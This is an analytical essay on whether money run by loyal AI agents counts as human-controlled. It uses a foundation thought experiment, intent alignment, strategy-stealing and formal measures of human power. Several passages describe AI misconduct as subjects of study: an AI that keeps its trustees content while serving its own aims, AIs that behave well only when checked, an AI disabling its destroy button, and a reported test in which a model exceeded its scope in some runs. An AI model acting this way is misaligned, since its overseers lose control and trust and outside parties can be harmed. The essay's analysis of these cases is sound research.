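# Whether resources directed by intent-aligned AI agents count as human-controlled

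## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. People have begun to let such agents handle real money for them. When an agent directs resources for someone and faithfully tries to do what that person wants, it is unclear whether the resources remain under human control or have passed to the AI. Any estimate of how much of the world humans still run depends on whether it counts the resources that loyal AI agents manage as human-controlled.

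Suppose the human trustees of a charitable foundation hand its entire $1 billion to an AI, which then makes every investment and every grant. The trustees meet, read the reports and let the AI continue. Does the money still count as human-controlled?

One way to answer is to count money as controlled by whoever decides how to use it. The AI picks the shares, the grantees and the amounts, so this decision tally counts 100% of the money as AI-controlled. Another way is to count money as controlled by the people or AI whose wishes guide its use. If the AI does its best to spend as the board would want, this wishes tally counts 100% of the money as human-controlled. People use both ideas in everyday life. A woman with a human fund manager says "my savings", but a broker who wants to know what her account will buy tomorrow phones the manager.

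The tallies use the same facts but give opposite totals, and the gap grows as delegation spreads. If every foundation, and then every pension fund and ministry, delegated as this foundation has, the decision tally would show humanity losing control of nearly everything, while the wishes tally would show no change.

Smaller cases already exist. AI agents manage real money for private investors, as Small (2026) reported in *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments*, and Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who hand their stock portfolios to such agents. In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over the larger issue of whether humans should willingly step aside for AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Dario Amodei, the head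 of the AI company Anthropic, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, used this reply to distinguish machines that govern people from machines that independently do more of the deciding. The foundation is hard to classify this way because nobody has appointed its AI to govern anyone, but the AI alone decides where a billion dollars goes.

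### Principals, delegation and the human share of control

The board is the principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The board delegated decisions about the money, meaning it gave an agent the authority to make them on its behalf.

Recent writing on AI agents defines delegation in different ways. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails their users, treats it as a transfer of authority to execute tasks. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add responsibility and accountability to what the principal transfers. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes delegated agency as a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, which the principal hands over while keeping the authority that a mandate records. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns people who let software operate their online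 accounts, includes revocability in the definition, meaning that the principal can change or end the arrangement. On this view, delegation without revocability begins to resemble a transfer of the account itself.

Definitions like these can settle the question in advance. If delegation requires that the principal can take back what it delegates, then a board that can never recover its billion has not delegated the money, and all delegated money counts as human-controlled by definition. The less demanding definition of delegation, authority to decide on the principal's behalf, is better here because it leaves the question open.

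The human share of control is the fraction of resources or influence that humans, rather than AI systems, control. Let H stand for what humans direct themselves, D for what they have delegated to faithful AI agents, and U for what AI systems hold and use for aims of their own. The two tallies then give:

- Decision tally: human share = H / (H + D + U)
- Wishes tally: human share = (H + D) / (H + D + U)

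With invented figures of 10, 89 and 1, the human share is 10% on the decision tally and 99% on the wishes tally, because D (the 89) counts as human-controlled only on the wishes tally.

People who write about AI risk reason about shares of power, but they do not all count them the same way. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats power as flexible influence over the future, puts humanity's present share at 100%, and equates the fear of an AI catastrophe with the fear that AI systems will end up with roughly all power. For that to happen, humanity must first irreversibly give up some of its power. So delegating power that humans can take back does not, by itself, seem to lower their share.

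*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, is closer to the decision tally. Even if developers work out how to align an AI with its user, Mowshowitz expects people to voluntarily give AIs more and more power, until AIs control the future and "an ever-increasing share of its real resources". Someone who counted by wishes could not say that AIs controlled these things, at least while the AIs stayed loyal.

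### What it means for an AI to be intent-aligned

Both camps need a definition of a loyal AI, and a common one comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment".

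The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help H. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, fail to realise that H would mind it, or even build an unaligned AI by accident, and still be aligned. Knowing H better would make the assistant better at helping, but not more aligned. So if the foundation's AI puts $50 million into a vaccine that fails, the failure does not make it disloyal to the board. Good results are also little evidence of alignment, since an AI with quite different aims might fund excellent hospitals if doing so served those aims.

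"What H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* and *de re*, and Christiano intends the first. Suppose A buys apples for H because A thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, A's goal is "whatever H wants", and A is pursuing that goal with a false belief about what H wants. On the *de re* reading, the goal would have to be the thing H in fact wants, oranges, which A is not pursuing. The apple-buyer is therefore aligned in Christiano's sense. An AI that spent the entire endowment on the wrong cause because it had misjudged what the trustees wanted would likewise still be intent-aligned.

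An aligned AI would try to avoid such errors by asking, but would have to judge when to ask. In Christiano's account, it weighs how much the decision matters to H, how confident it is, and how annoying H would find the interruption. Depending on those judgements, a perfectly aligned AI might consult the trustees every week or hardly ever.

Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what a motive is in an AI system. It seems wrong to equate the motive with the objective that training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not try to maximise it. Christiano finds "what H wants" even more problematic. A board adds another difficulty, since trustees disagree and somebody has to decide which of their wishes count as the board's.

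Legal title does not easily settle whether people control a resource. In the interview with Filan, Christiano described how failure might look if people handed most work to unaligned AI systems. They would be like a rich person who has a ton of money on paper but whose instructions to subordinates never have any effect. Trustees with an unaligned AI could end up in that position while still being named on every account.

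### The strategy-stealing assumption

In another argument, Christiano explicitly counts resources held by aligned AI as human-controlled. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. However cleverly the AI uses its 1%, the humans can split into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and every coalition can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. All 100 players then have equal resources and the same strategy, so each can expect 1% of the eventual influence, and the human coalitions together can expect to keep 99%.

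The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can do something comparable and gain about as much. The influence they gain must also be flexible, meaning that humans can decide later what to use it for. Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to reason with, though not strictly true.

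The arithmetic comes from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions simply swap shares. Taylor showed that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, given the policy of the players outside it.

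In the proof, the large coalition forms k − 1 groups, each as big as the opposing side, and each group independently follows the opponents' policy. Any players left over may do as they like. By symmetry, each group has the same expected share, s, as the opponents. The expected shares of the k − 1 groups and the opponents add up to ks, which cannot exceed 1, so s is at most 1/k. The large coalition gets the rest, which is at least 99% when k = 100. A minority has no such protection, because Taylor also constructed symmetric games in which any majority can take almost everything.

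The theorem doesn't determine who belongs to the human side. In Taylor's discussion, the players are AI systems, and the result is good news provided that a large majority of powerful AI systems share human values. Christiano's version starts instead with resources that humans control. Connecting the two versions requires counting aligned AI systems' resources as human, which Christiano does. In his version, an aligned AI makes money the way an unaligned AI would and keeps it in its own bank account, and the money still counts towards the human 99%.

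The conclusion depends heavily on this premise, which determines how resources are counted. In the invented figures, humans hold 10% of resources, aligned AI agents hold 89% and unaligned AI holds 1%. This same distribution gives humans 99% on the wishes tally, so the theorem applies with k = 100. On the decision tally they have only 10%, which makes them a minority, and the theorem provides no guarantee for them.

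Many of the known objections to strategy-stealing raise serious doubts about whether a 99% human share would last, but they don't address whether humans held 99% to begin with. Some strategies are hard to copy. An AI that can do without living things could threaten to release a plague, and humans could not credibly make the same threat. Humans may also care less about the far future. If an AI with 1% of the resources devotes all of them to long-run influence and humans devote a tenth of their 99%, the AI can expect about 9% of the influence (1 part against 9.9) instead of 1%. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, a forum discussion, disputes that the situation is unit-sum, because a war or a scramble for space could destroy part of what the parties are competing for.

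### Four versions of the foundation

The example so far leaves open what the AI pursues and whether the board can dismiss it. The AI might follow the board's wishes as they change, stick to the wishes the board had at the start, or pursue something else altogether. Four combinations are enough to distinguish these two factors.

| Version | What the AI pursues | Can the board dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|
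| A | The board's wishes as they change | Yes |
| B | The board's wishes as they stood on day one | No |
| C | The board's wishes as they change | No |
| D | Aims of its own | Yes, at will |

Suppose the trustees at first care most about malaria, but five years later they think the money would do more good in schools. In version A, the AI moves the grants to schools, and the trustees could have replaced it if it had not. In version B, the AI keeps paying for malaria treatment, as the trustees originally wanted, and they cannot vote to change that. In version C, the money goes to schools, and an outsider who saw only the list of grants could not tell C from A. In version D, the AI has its own project, such as growing a favoured field of research. It funds schools only as far as this helps the project or keeps the trustees content, and they can dismiss it at any time without giving a reason.

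The trustees "can dismiss" the AI if they have the legal right to do so and the money actually comes back when they use it. Whether it comes back depends in part on the AI's corrigibility, its readiness to accept correction or shutdown. A and C differ only in whether the trustees can dismiss the AI, B and C only in whether the AI keeps up with the board's changes of mind, and A and D only in the AI's loyalty.

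Christiano's definition of intent alignment clearly covers A and C and excludes D. B is harder to place because the definition is in the present tense. B's AI fits it on day one, when it is trying to do what the board wants, but five years later it is still trying to do what the board wanted on day one.

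## What it takes for a person to control a resource

Intent alignment depends on the AI's motives, but whether the trustees control the foundation's money also depends on what they can get the AI to do and what they could do if it stopped following their wishes. Besides the tests that courts and accountants use, there are several philosophical and mathematical accounts of control. Most were developed for other cases, such as slavery, armed drones or AI systems that seize power, so they need some adjustment to apply to a loyal delegate. On nearly all of them, the trustees control the money in version A. The accounts disagree sharply about version C, in which the AI follows the board's wishes as they change but the board cannot dismiss it.

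### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

People who fear that AI will disempower humans may mean any of three losses, which *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) calls domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Domination is illegitimate power over other people, where power is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Such power can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to do things, above all to build a good life with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This definition does not require many humans to have influence, so humanity as a species would not be disenfranchised even if one human dictator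 decided everything on a whim.

Bales assumes that AI systems grab power and do not care whether humans flourish. Neither is true of a loyal delegate, so applying these categories to one goes beyond Bales's own argument. Bales mentions but sets aside a closer possibility, that people might deploy AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or steer.

A loyal AI seems unlikely to incapacitate its own principals. The trustees can eat, work and see their friends in all four versions. An AI can also gain abilities without reducing anyone else's, just as a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer leaves patients better off too. Bales considers mass incapacitation plausible mainly when an AI's goals are so large and long-lasting that it never has enough resources. The AI in D might have such a goal, but the AIs in A and C would have one only if the board did.

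Domination by a loyal AI is easier to imagine, but the victims would probably be people other than its principal. Suppose a dictator owns loyal AI systems that run every firm and police station in a country. The wishes tally does not measure how humans divide power among themselves, so it would put the human share of control there at 100% even though almost everyone in the country would be powerless.

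The human share comes closest to measuring disenfranchisement. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a far larger civilisation. Nobody in this future is incapacitated, but humans have no say in most of what happens. If "influence" means making the decisions, loyal delegates would also disenfranchise humans simply by doing their job, but they would not if it means supplying the aims. In a footnote, Bales leans towards the second meaning and suggests that if humans died out but left a plan for AI systems to enact, humanity would in a sense be directing civilisation.

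Such a plan is version B on the largest scale. B's AI could keep carrying out the board's original wishes after every trustee had died. If a plan left by the dead counts as human direction, B's billion counts as human-controlled, even though the living trustees, who now want schools, have no influence over it. The word "humanity" obscures this because it covers both the people who made the plan and the people who have to live with it.

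### A kind master is still a master

Bales concentrates on AI systems that actually use their power over humans. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) Bales cites, holds that people can be unfree even if nobody ever uses power against them. One example is a slave whose kind master lets him work, marry and travel as he likes. The master could withdraw this permission at any time, for no reason, so the slave has to watch the master's moods and stay on his good side. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree even without interference, because freedom requires non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with a person at will.

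Robert Sparrow applies this idea to AI in *Friendly AI Will Still be our Master*. According to Bales, Sparrow argues that people should want to avoid domination even if the AI never exercises its power. In version C, the AI has so far done everything the trustees wanted, but they could do nothing if it stopped tomorrow. On Sparrow's view, the money reaches the schools only because the AI allows it.

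One reply is that the trustees chose this AI and gave it its task, whereas slaves do not choose their masters. The trustees also gave it power only over a fund, and they remain free to resign, criticise it in public or start another foundation. Their position looks more like that of the basketball players, who agreed to have a coach.

The reply has some force, but appointment only explains how the AI got its power and doesn't limit what the AI can do with that power now. Someone who signs a contract of lifelong servitude has also chosen his master. Basketball players, unlike C's trustees, can usually get rid of a bad coach or leave. Bales suggests, drawing on Pettit and the philosopher Amy Allen, that the legitimacy of power plausibly depends in part on whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. A's trustees can stop such use by dismissing the AI, while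 C's trustees can only rely on its loyalty.

A defender of C could answer that an AI's loyalty may be much firmer than a master's kindness. If the AI were built so that it could only ever want what the board wants, it would be odd to say that it "could" turn on them. That may be true, but the trustees would need some way of knowing that the AI was built this way, and they would be staking a billion dollars on being right.

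Holding money that people once had also doesn't seem enough for an AI to dominate them. The question of who controls a resource needs only a modest version of Pettit's idea, that people control a resource only if nobody else can redirect it against their will and get away with it. A passes this test, and B and C fail. D passes too, at least if the trustees are attentive, because its AI keeps its position only as long as they allow, much like an employee with private ambitions. The modest version therefore has the awkward result that the trustees control the money when a disloyal AI runs it but not when a perfectly loyal one does.

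### Tracking and tracing

A different account grew out of the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and intended it to also cover civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They argue that a human presence is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. The same is true of trustees who approve a 400-page list of grants every quarter without opening it.

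Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control their actions if whatever produces their decisions responds to reasons and is their own. For example, an agoraphobic person's decisions do not respond to his reasons if he sees someone in trouble on the street and knows he ought to help, but cannot go out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to decisions that people make through machines, which gives them two conditions, tracking and tracing.

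Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the humans behind it, and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Similarly, a system tracks people's reasons only if it would have behaved differently had their reasons been different, so good results are not enough. They also describe image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Version D could hide a similar problem. If the AI's private project is vaccine research, a board that wants to fight malaria might be delighted for years with its grants to malaria vaccine laboratories, and discover the problem only when it wanted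 to fund schools.

A system can track people's reasons without those people operating it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* defines tracking as the degree to which a machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals, whereas classic engineering theories of control concentrate on the causal link between controller and machine. A's and C's AIs would still track their trustees' reasons if the trustees stayed at home for a year. B's AI stops tracking its trustees' reasons once they change their minds. D's AI tracks its trustees' reasons a little, because it will fund some schools if it expects to lose its position otherwise.

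In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, however, the reasons can come from designers, programmers or legislators as well as from the principal. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, illustrates the difficulty this creates with a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. It's far from clear that the car should refuse. If the foundation's AI declined to pay a trustee's cousin because the law forbids it, humans would still control the money, but those humans would include the legislators.

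Kozlovski also points out that reasons often fail to settle a choice. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal. Trustees who care about both health and education may be in the same position when they have $10 million left for either bed nets or classrooms. An AI that responded perfectly to all their reasons would still have to pick, and another equally loyal AI might pick the other option. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski also discusses, thinks people shape who they are by committing to one option in such choices. If the AI makes the choice, the trustees' wishes narrow the options but don't determine which one gets the money. This is a weakness in the wishes tally, and a large one if Raz was right that most choices are like this.

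Tracing requires that at least one human can answer for what the system does. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, explains that this person may be a designer or a user. In Kozlovski's summary, the person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. They can have this understanding before the outcome occurs. A drunk driver may be unfit to make decisions when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a pilot who will have to defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency should find out before take-off whether it will let him do what he ought to. If he checked properly and the system was badly designed, responsibility may lie with its designers.

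Tracing can fail even when everyone has behaved reasonably. Kozlovski discusses a hypothetical executive, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant, April, on the advice of an accredited hiring system. The system has a bias against Black women that Herbert cannot see. He can explain why he took its advice but not why April didn't get the job, and Kozlovski concludes that he has become little more than a messenger.

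An aligned AI could put the trustees in Herbert's position without any bias. Suppose the trustees of version A want as many children as possible to survive to the age of five. The AI is doing its best to achieve this, and it stops funding a particular clinic after thousands of comparisons that no trustee or engineer can follow. The system passes the tracking condition, because the AI would have decided differently if the board had wanted something else or if the clinic had saved more children. But no human can explain the decision to the clinic's director, and no engineer understood the system well enough in advance to take responsibility for such decisions. The system therefore fails the tracing condition, even though the AI is aligned, its decision may have been right and the board could dismiss it immediately.

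How much this matters depends on why one cares about control. If the concern is where the money goes, a failure of tracing seems less serious than a failure of tracking, because the board is still getting what it wants, even if it cannot explain every grant. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that a system respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". If no human understands the AI, it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate that it still tracks the board's reasons.

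### Would a different wish have made a difference?

The idea behind tracking also works as a test without the surrounding theory of responsibility. This counterfactual test is whether the outcome would have changed if the principal had wanted something else and everything else had stayed the same.

Suppose that in year five the trustees might want to fund malaria treatment, schools, clean water or vaccine research. In versions A and C, the money goes to whichever they want. In B, it goes to malaria treatment whatever they now want. In D, if the AI's own project is vaccine research and the trustees never check, the money goes to that project whatever they want. In a year when the trustees wanted malaria treatment, A, B and C would look identical.

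However, the test must specify when the wish being varied is held. If B's board had wanted schools on day one, B's AI would have funded schools ever since, so B passes if one varies the original wish. B fails if one varies the present wish, which is the relevant one for whether the trustees control the money now.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a formal measure of human power that works much like a counterfactual test with a numerical score. They wanted to design an AI that would increase people's power without having to guess their aims, so they needed a way to measure power that did not depend on what anyone actually wants. Their measure is roughly the number of different goals a person could achieve if she had them. The power W of a person h in situation s is

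W(h, s) = log₂ Σ V(h, s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals g. V is the probability that goal g comes about if h has that goal and acts on it, given how the AI and other people behave and the mistakes h is likely to make. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that a reliable choice counts for more than an unreliable one. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. The unit is the bit, and a person who can choose for certain between k goals has log₂ k bits of power.

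Applied to the four goals, and ignoring delays, the formula gives:

- **A and C:** each goal has probability 1, so the sum is 4 and the board has 2 bits.
- **B:** one goal has probability 1 and the others 0, so the sum is 1 and the board has 0 bits.
- **D:** if the trustees never check, the board has 0 bits, as in B. If they have a 50% chance of noticing that the AI is ignoring them and replacing it in time, the sum is 1 + 3 × (½)² = 1.75, or about 0.8 bits. If they always notice in time, they have 2 bits.

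Scores can also be negative. If the money went to one of the four causes at random, the board would score −2 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a formula of the same form from a list of axioms, and suggests reading such a score to mean that chance has all the power and the person has none.

The 2025 paper gives an example of delegation in which an AI can do either of two tasks for a person. If it simply does one, she has no choice and therefore 0 bits of power, even if it was the task she wanted. If it commits to doing one task when she presses the left button and the other when she presses the right, and she makes no mistakes, she has 1 bit. If it plans to obey the buttons but doesn't tell her which is which, she can only guess. With ζ = 2, this gives her −1 bit, which is less than if the AI had acted without her input. So delegation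 can increase a person's power, but only if she knows how to direct the delegate. An AI that guessed her wish correctly would meet Christiano's definition of alignment, but on this measure it would give her a choice only if it would have guessed differently had her wish been different.

The measure also counts choices that other people make for a person as part of that person's power. Heitzig and Potham think it plausible that a person's power in bits grows in proportion to her money when she can use it to pay others to make independent choices in her favour. This is close to the wishes tally, but adds the requirement that the agents would have followed other wishes too.

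With only four goals on the list, the measure cannot distinguish A from C. But the trustees might also care whether this AI stays. Combining each of the four goals with either keeping or dismissing the AI gives eight possible goals. A's board can achieve all eight, assuming it can find a competent replacement, so it has 3 bits. C's board can achieve only the four in which the AI stays, so it still has 2. The measure therefore counts the right to dismiss the AI as power only if the listed goals specify whether the AI stays.

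This right may count for too little. In both papers, Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that tries to maximise human power and can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. They find that it would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because humans could achieve less without its help. So an AI built to increase human power on this measure would tend to turn version A into something closer to C. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume there is a small chance that it will break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to keep them from becoming too dependent on it.

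The measure also does not give the human's *share* of control. In another of their examples, an AI opens boxes of switches that each control some aspect of the world. It hands over the switches with human-readable labels and keeps the rest, which are the majority, so the human gains power with every box but the AI gains more.

### What divides the accounts

The accounts differ on whether control requires that the principal's wishes are served, that the outcome would still match those wishes if they changed, or that the principal can step in.

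Getting what one wants from a resource is not enough to control it. A farmer who wants rain and gets it does not control the weather, and a board that happened to want vaccine research would not thereby control D's AI. Tracking, the counterfactual test and the formal measure all also require that the resource would respond if the person's wishes were different, which seems to be the minimum for control. B fails this requirement once the trustees have changed their minds, unless control by their former selves is enough.

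Non-domination requires that the principal be able to step in, whether or not they do. But if D's trustees never notice what the AI is doing, their right to dismiss it doesn't help the schools. Whether they notice depends on real authority, which often lies with whoever has the information. The ability to step in seems to matter mainly because it makes a disloyal AI more responsive and protects the board of a loyal AI in case the AI's loyalty fails.

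This makes C the hardest version to classify. Its trustees get everything that A's trustees get, as long as the AI stays loyal. Anyone less than certain that it will has a strong reason to prefer A. If its loyalty were certain, there would be little reason to prefer A apart from Pettit's objection to living by another's permission.

The table shows whether the trustees control the billion on each account in year five, after they have turned from malaria to schools.

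| Account | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disenfranchisement, if influence means supplying the aims | Yes | Only through their old plan | Yes | No, unless they step in |
| Non-domination | Yes | No | No | Yes, if they pay attention |
| Tracking | Yes | No | Yes | Only as far as the AI fears dismissal |
| Tracing | If some human can answer for the AI | If some human can answer for the AI | If some human can answer for the AI | If some human can answer for the AI |
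| Counterfactual test (formal measure, four goals) | Yes (2 bits) | No (0 bits) | Yes (2 bits) | Depends on their vigilance (0 to 2 bits) |

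## How imperfect alignment changes the count

The AIs in the four versions of the foundation are either wholly loyal to some set of the board's wishes or not loyal at all. A real agent might be loyal most of the time, or on most matters, or with a probability that nobody knows exactly. If the trustees' AI is 95% aligned, whether $950 million of their $1 billion counts as human-controlled depends on what the 95% measures, and on whether alignment can be measured as a percentage at all.

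### Is alignment a matter of degree?

Christiano and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued about this in 2021. Critch had described AI-run companies that compete until they stop benefiting people, and Christiano asked why a company would behave like that if its AI was aligned with the shareholders. Critch answered that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. Critch used the word to mean a quantity, or the process of increasing it.

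Critch's reason was that he expected researchers to find ways to make AI systems more aligned, but no way to guarantee perfect alignment, and a shortfall too small to matter in one decision can matter a great deal after a million. He allowed that an AI aligned well enough might tend to become perfectly aligned, in which case "aligned" could mean "close enough to get there". But he doubted that many systems would be close enough, or that anyone could say how close was enough without considering the AI's surroundings, such as how hard other parties bargain.

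Critch described an AI chief executive whose board meets with it regularly to keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI might warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Critch wasn't sure whether Christiano would call this AI aligned. It is following instructions, and the board is content with each decision given the competition.

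Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, though he thought a single number oversimplified it. He still called an AI misaligned if it keeps its board content from one decision to the next while drifting ever further from what the board really wants, and he considered this a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. In his reading, the AI systems in Critch's story know they could do much better for their principals but don't care. He also considered an AI misaligned if it behaves well only when people can check.

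Another participant wondered whether the two really disagreed about how hard the check-ins would be. If a few people could correct the AI in a couple of days, it seems only slightly misaligned to begin with. Christiano's description fits better if correcting it would take a large part of the effort that went into training it.

Both men accept degrees, but they still disagree about what a shortfall consists of. Suppose the foundation's AI spends 95% of the money exactly as the trustees would want. If the other 5% goes on honest mistakes, the AI is fully aligned in Christiano's sense, like the assistant who bought apples. If the AI instead knows that the trustees would object to the 5% and spends it anyway, it looks like D's AI, and even the 95% may match their wishes only to keep them quiet. The accounts would look the same in both cases, but only the honest AI would follow the trustees if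 they changed their minds.

There is no sharp line between mistakes and disloyalty. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of Christiano's proposals, asked about an AI that misunderstands its user's values and so mistreats simulated minds the user would have wanted to protect. Christiano called this a moral error by an aligned AI. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, by contrast, is misaligned, and its secrecy is evidence that it knows its user would object. Wei Dai replied that some errors must be so severe that it no longer makes sense to say the AI is trying to do what its user wants. Christiano conceded that success may have no yes-or-no definition.

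Secrecy is still a useful clue for the trustees, because a foolish grant that an AI lists on page one of its report is probably a mistake, while one that it hides is probably not.

### A weighted share

If alignment has degrees, the wishes tally extends easily. Let r be the resources that an agent directs and a its alignment, from 0 to 1. Then, summing over all agents,

human share = Σ(r × a) / Σr

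Money that humans direct themselves gets a = 1. If every AI agent has an alignment of exactly 1 or 0, the formula reduces to the original wishes tally.

It is hard to say what *a* measures. Wei Dai suggested calling an AI X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that how good the future is depends largely on things unrelated to alignment, such as whether somebody accidentally blows up the world in a physics experiment. He also thought that an AI's behaviour with unlimited computing power would reveal little about its behaviour in the real world, where many of its errors come from an imperfect understanding of people.

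A single number may be the wrong measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, rates incidents with AI agents in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and, separately, by how deceptive it was. An agent that openly ignores its spending limit and one that keeps to the limit but lies about the results might both be given 0.95, yet the trustees would need to treat them very differently.

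Even if everyone agreed on the number, the same number could fit very different situations. Suppose the foundation divides its $1 billion among 100 AI agents, each with $10 million and an alignment of 0.95. The formula gives a human share of 95%, or $950 million.

If each agent spends 95% of its money as the trustees wish, the trustees lose control of exactly $50 million. If instead each agent has a 95% chance of being wholly loyal, independently of the others, about five agents will be disloyal. There is a 99% chance that no more than ten will be, which would leave the trustees in control of at least $900 million. If the agents are all copies of one AI that has a 95% chance of being loyal, the trustees have a 95% chance of controlling all the money and a 5% chance of controlling none of it.

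| What "0.95" means | Expected human share | Standard deviation | Chance that humans control nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent spends 95% of its money as the trustees wish | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Each agent is loyal with probability 0.95, independently | 95% | 2.2 points | About 1 in 10¹³⁰ |
| All agents are copies, loyal together with probability 0.95 | 95% | 21.8 points | 5% |

These differences should matter to the trustees even though the expected number of dollars is the same. If five independent agents out of 100 go wrong, the other 95 can help to find them, check their books and take over their work. If the agents are copies that go wrong together, the copies that the board appointed as auditors go wrong too. Similarly, if humanity is certain to lose 5% of its resources, it can use the other 95% to respond, but a 5% chance of losing everything is a 5% chance of being unable to respond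 at all. Any estimate of the expected share should therefore be reported with the chance of losing nearly everything.

In between are agents whose loyalties are correlated but not identical. If ρ is the correlation between the loyalties of any two of n agents with equal resources, the standard deviation of the human share is

√( a(1 − a) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ] )

With a = 0.95, n = 100 and a correlation ρ of only 0.1, the standard deviation is 7.2 percentage points, more than three times the figure for independent agents. Increasing n to a million only reduces it to 6.9 points, because the 1/n term shrinks towards zero but ρ stays at 0.1.

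Real agents probably have correlated loyalties, since many run on the same few models, but they don't act in unison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

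All 43 runs used the same model, so copies can share a tendency that shows up in only some of them. A foundation with 100 copies would then fall between the last two rows of the table. Using 34/43, or about 0.79, as this model's alignment in the formula would be a mistake, because the figure comes from a single kind of task, with safeguards off, and hacking challenges are not much like grant-making.

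Even a one-time loss of 5% may grow into a larger share of the total. Suppose the agents divert $50 million once and leave it invested, while the foundation keeps the remaining $950 million and gives away everything it earns. Both pots earn 5% a year. After 30 years the diverted pot has grown to $216 million, about 19% of the total, and after 50 years it makes up 38%. The earlier worry about strategy-stealing applies here on a small scale, because those who save for the long run gain on those who spend.

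### Agents that are loyal while the stakes are low

An AI agent's alignment may also depend on how much is at stake. Suppose one AI runs the whole $1 billion and makes 1,000 grants, 950 of $100,000 and 50 of $18.1 million. It makes every small grant as the trustees would want and uses every large one for its own project. Counting grants would put the human-controlled share at 95%. But the small grants total $95 million, so only 9.5% of the money goes where the trustees want.

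Weighting each decision by the money involved easily corrects this error. An AI that has not yet had a large decision to make is a much harder case. Suppose it has made 1,000 small grants without fault, and the trustees now give it control over the whole endowment. Its record supports an alignment of 1 for small grants. For large ones, the record is good evidence only if the AI's alignment doesn't depend on the amount of money involved, which is what the trustees need to find out.

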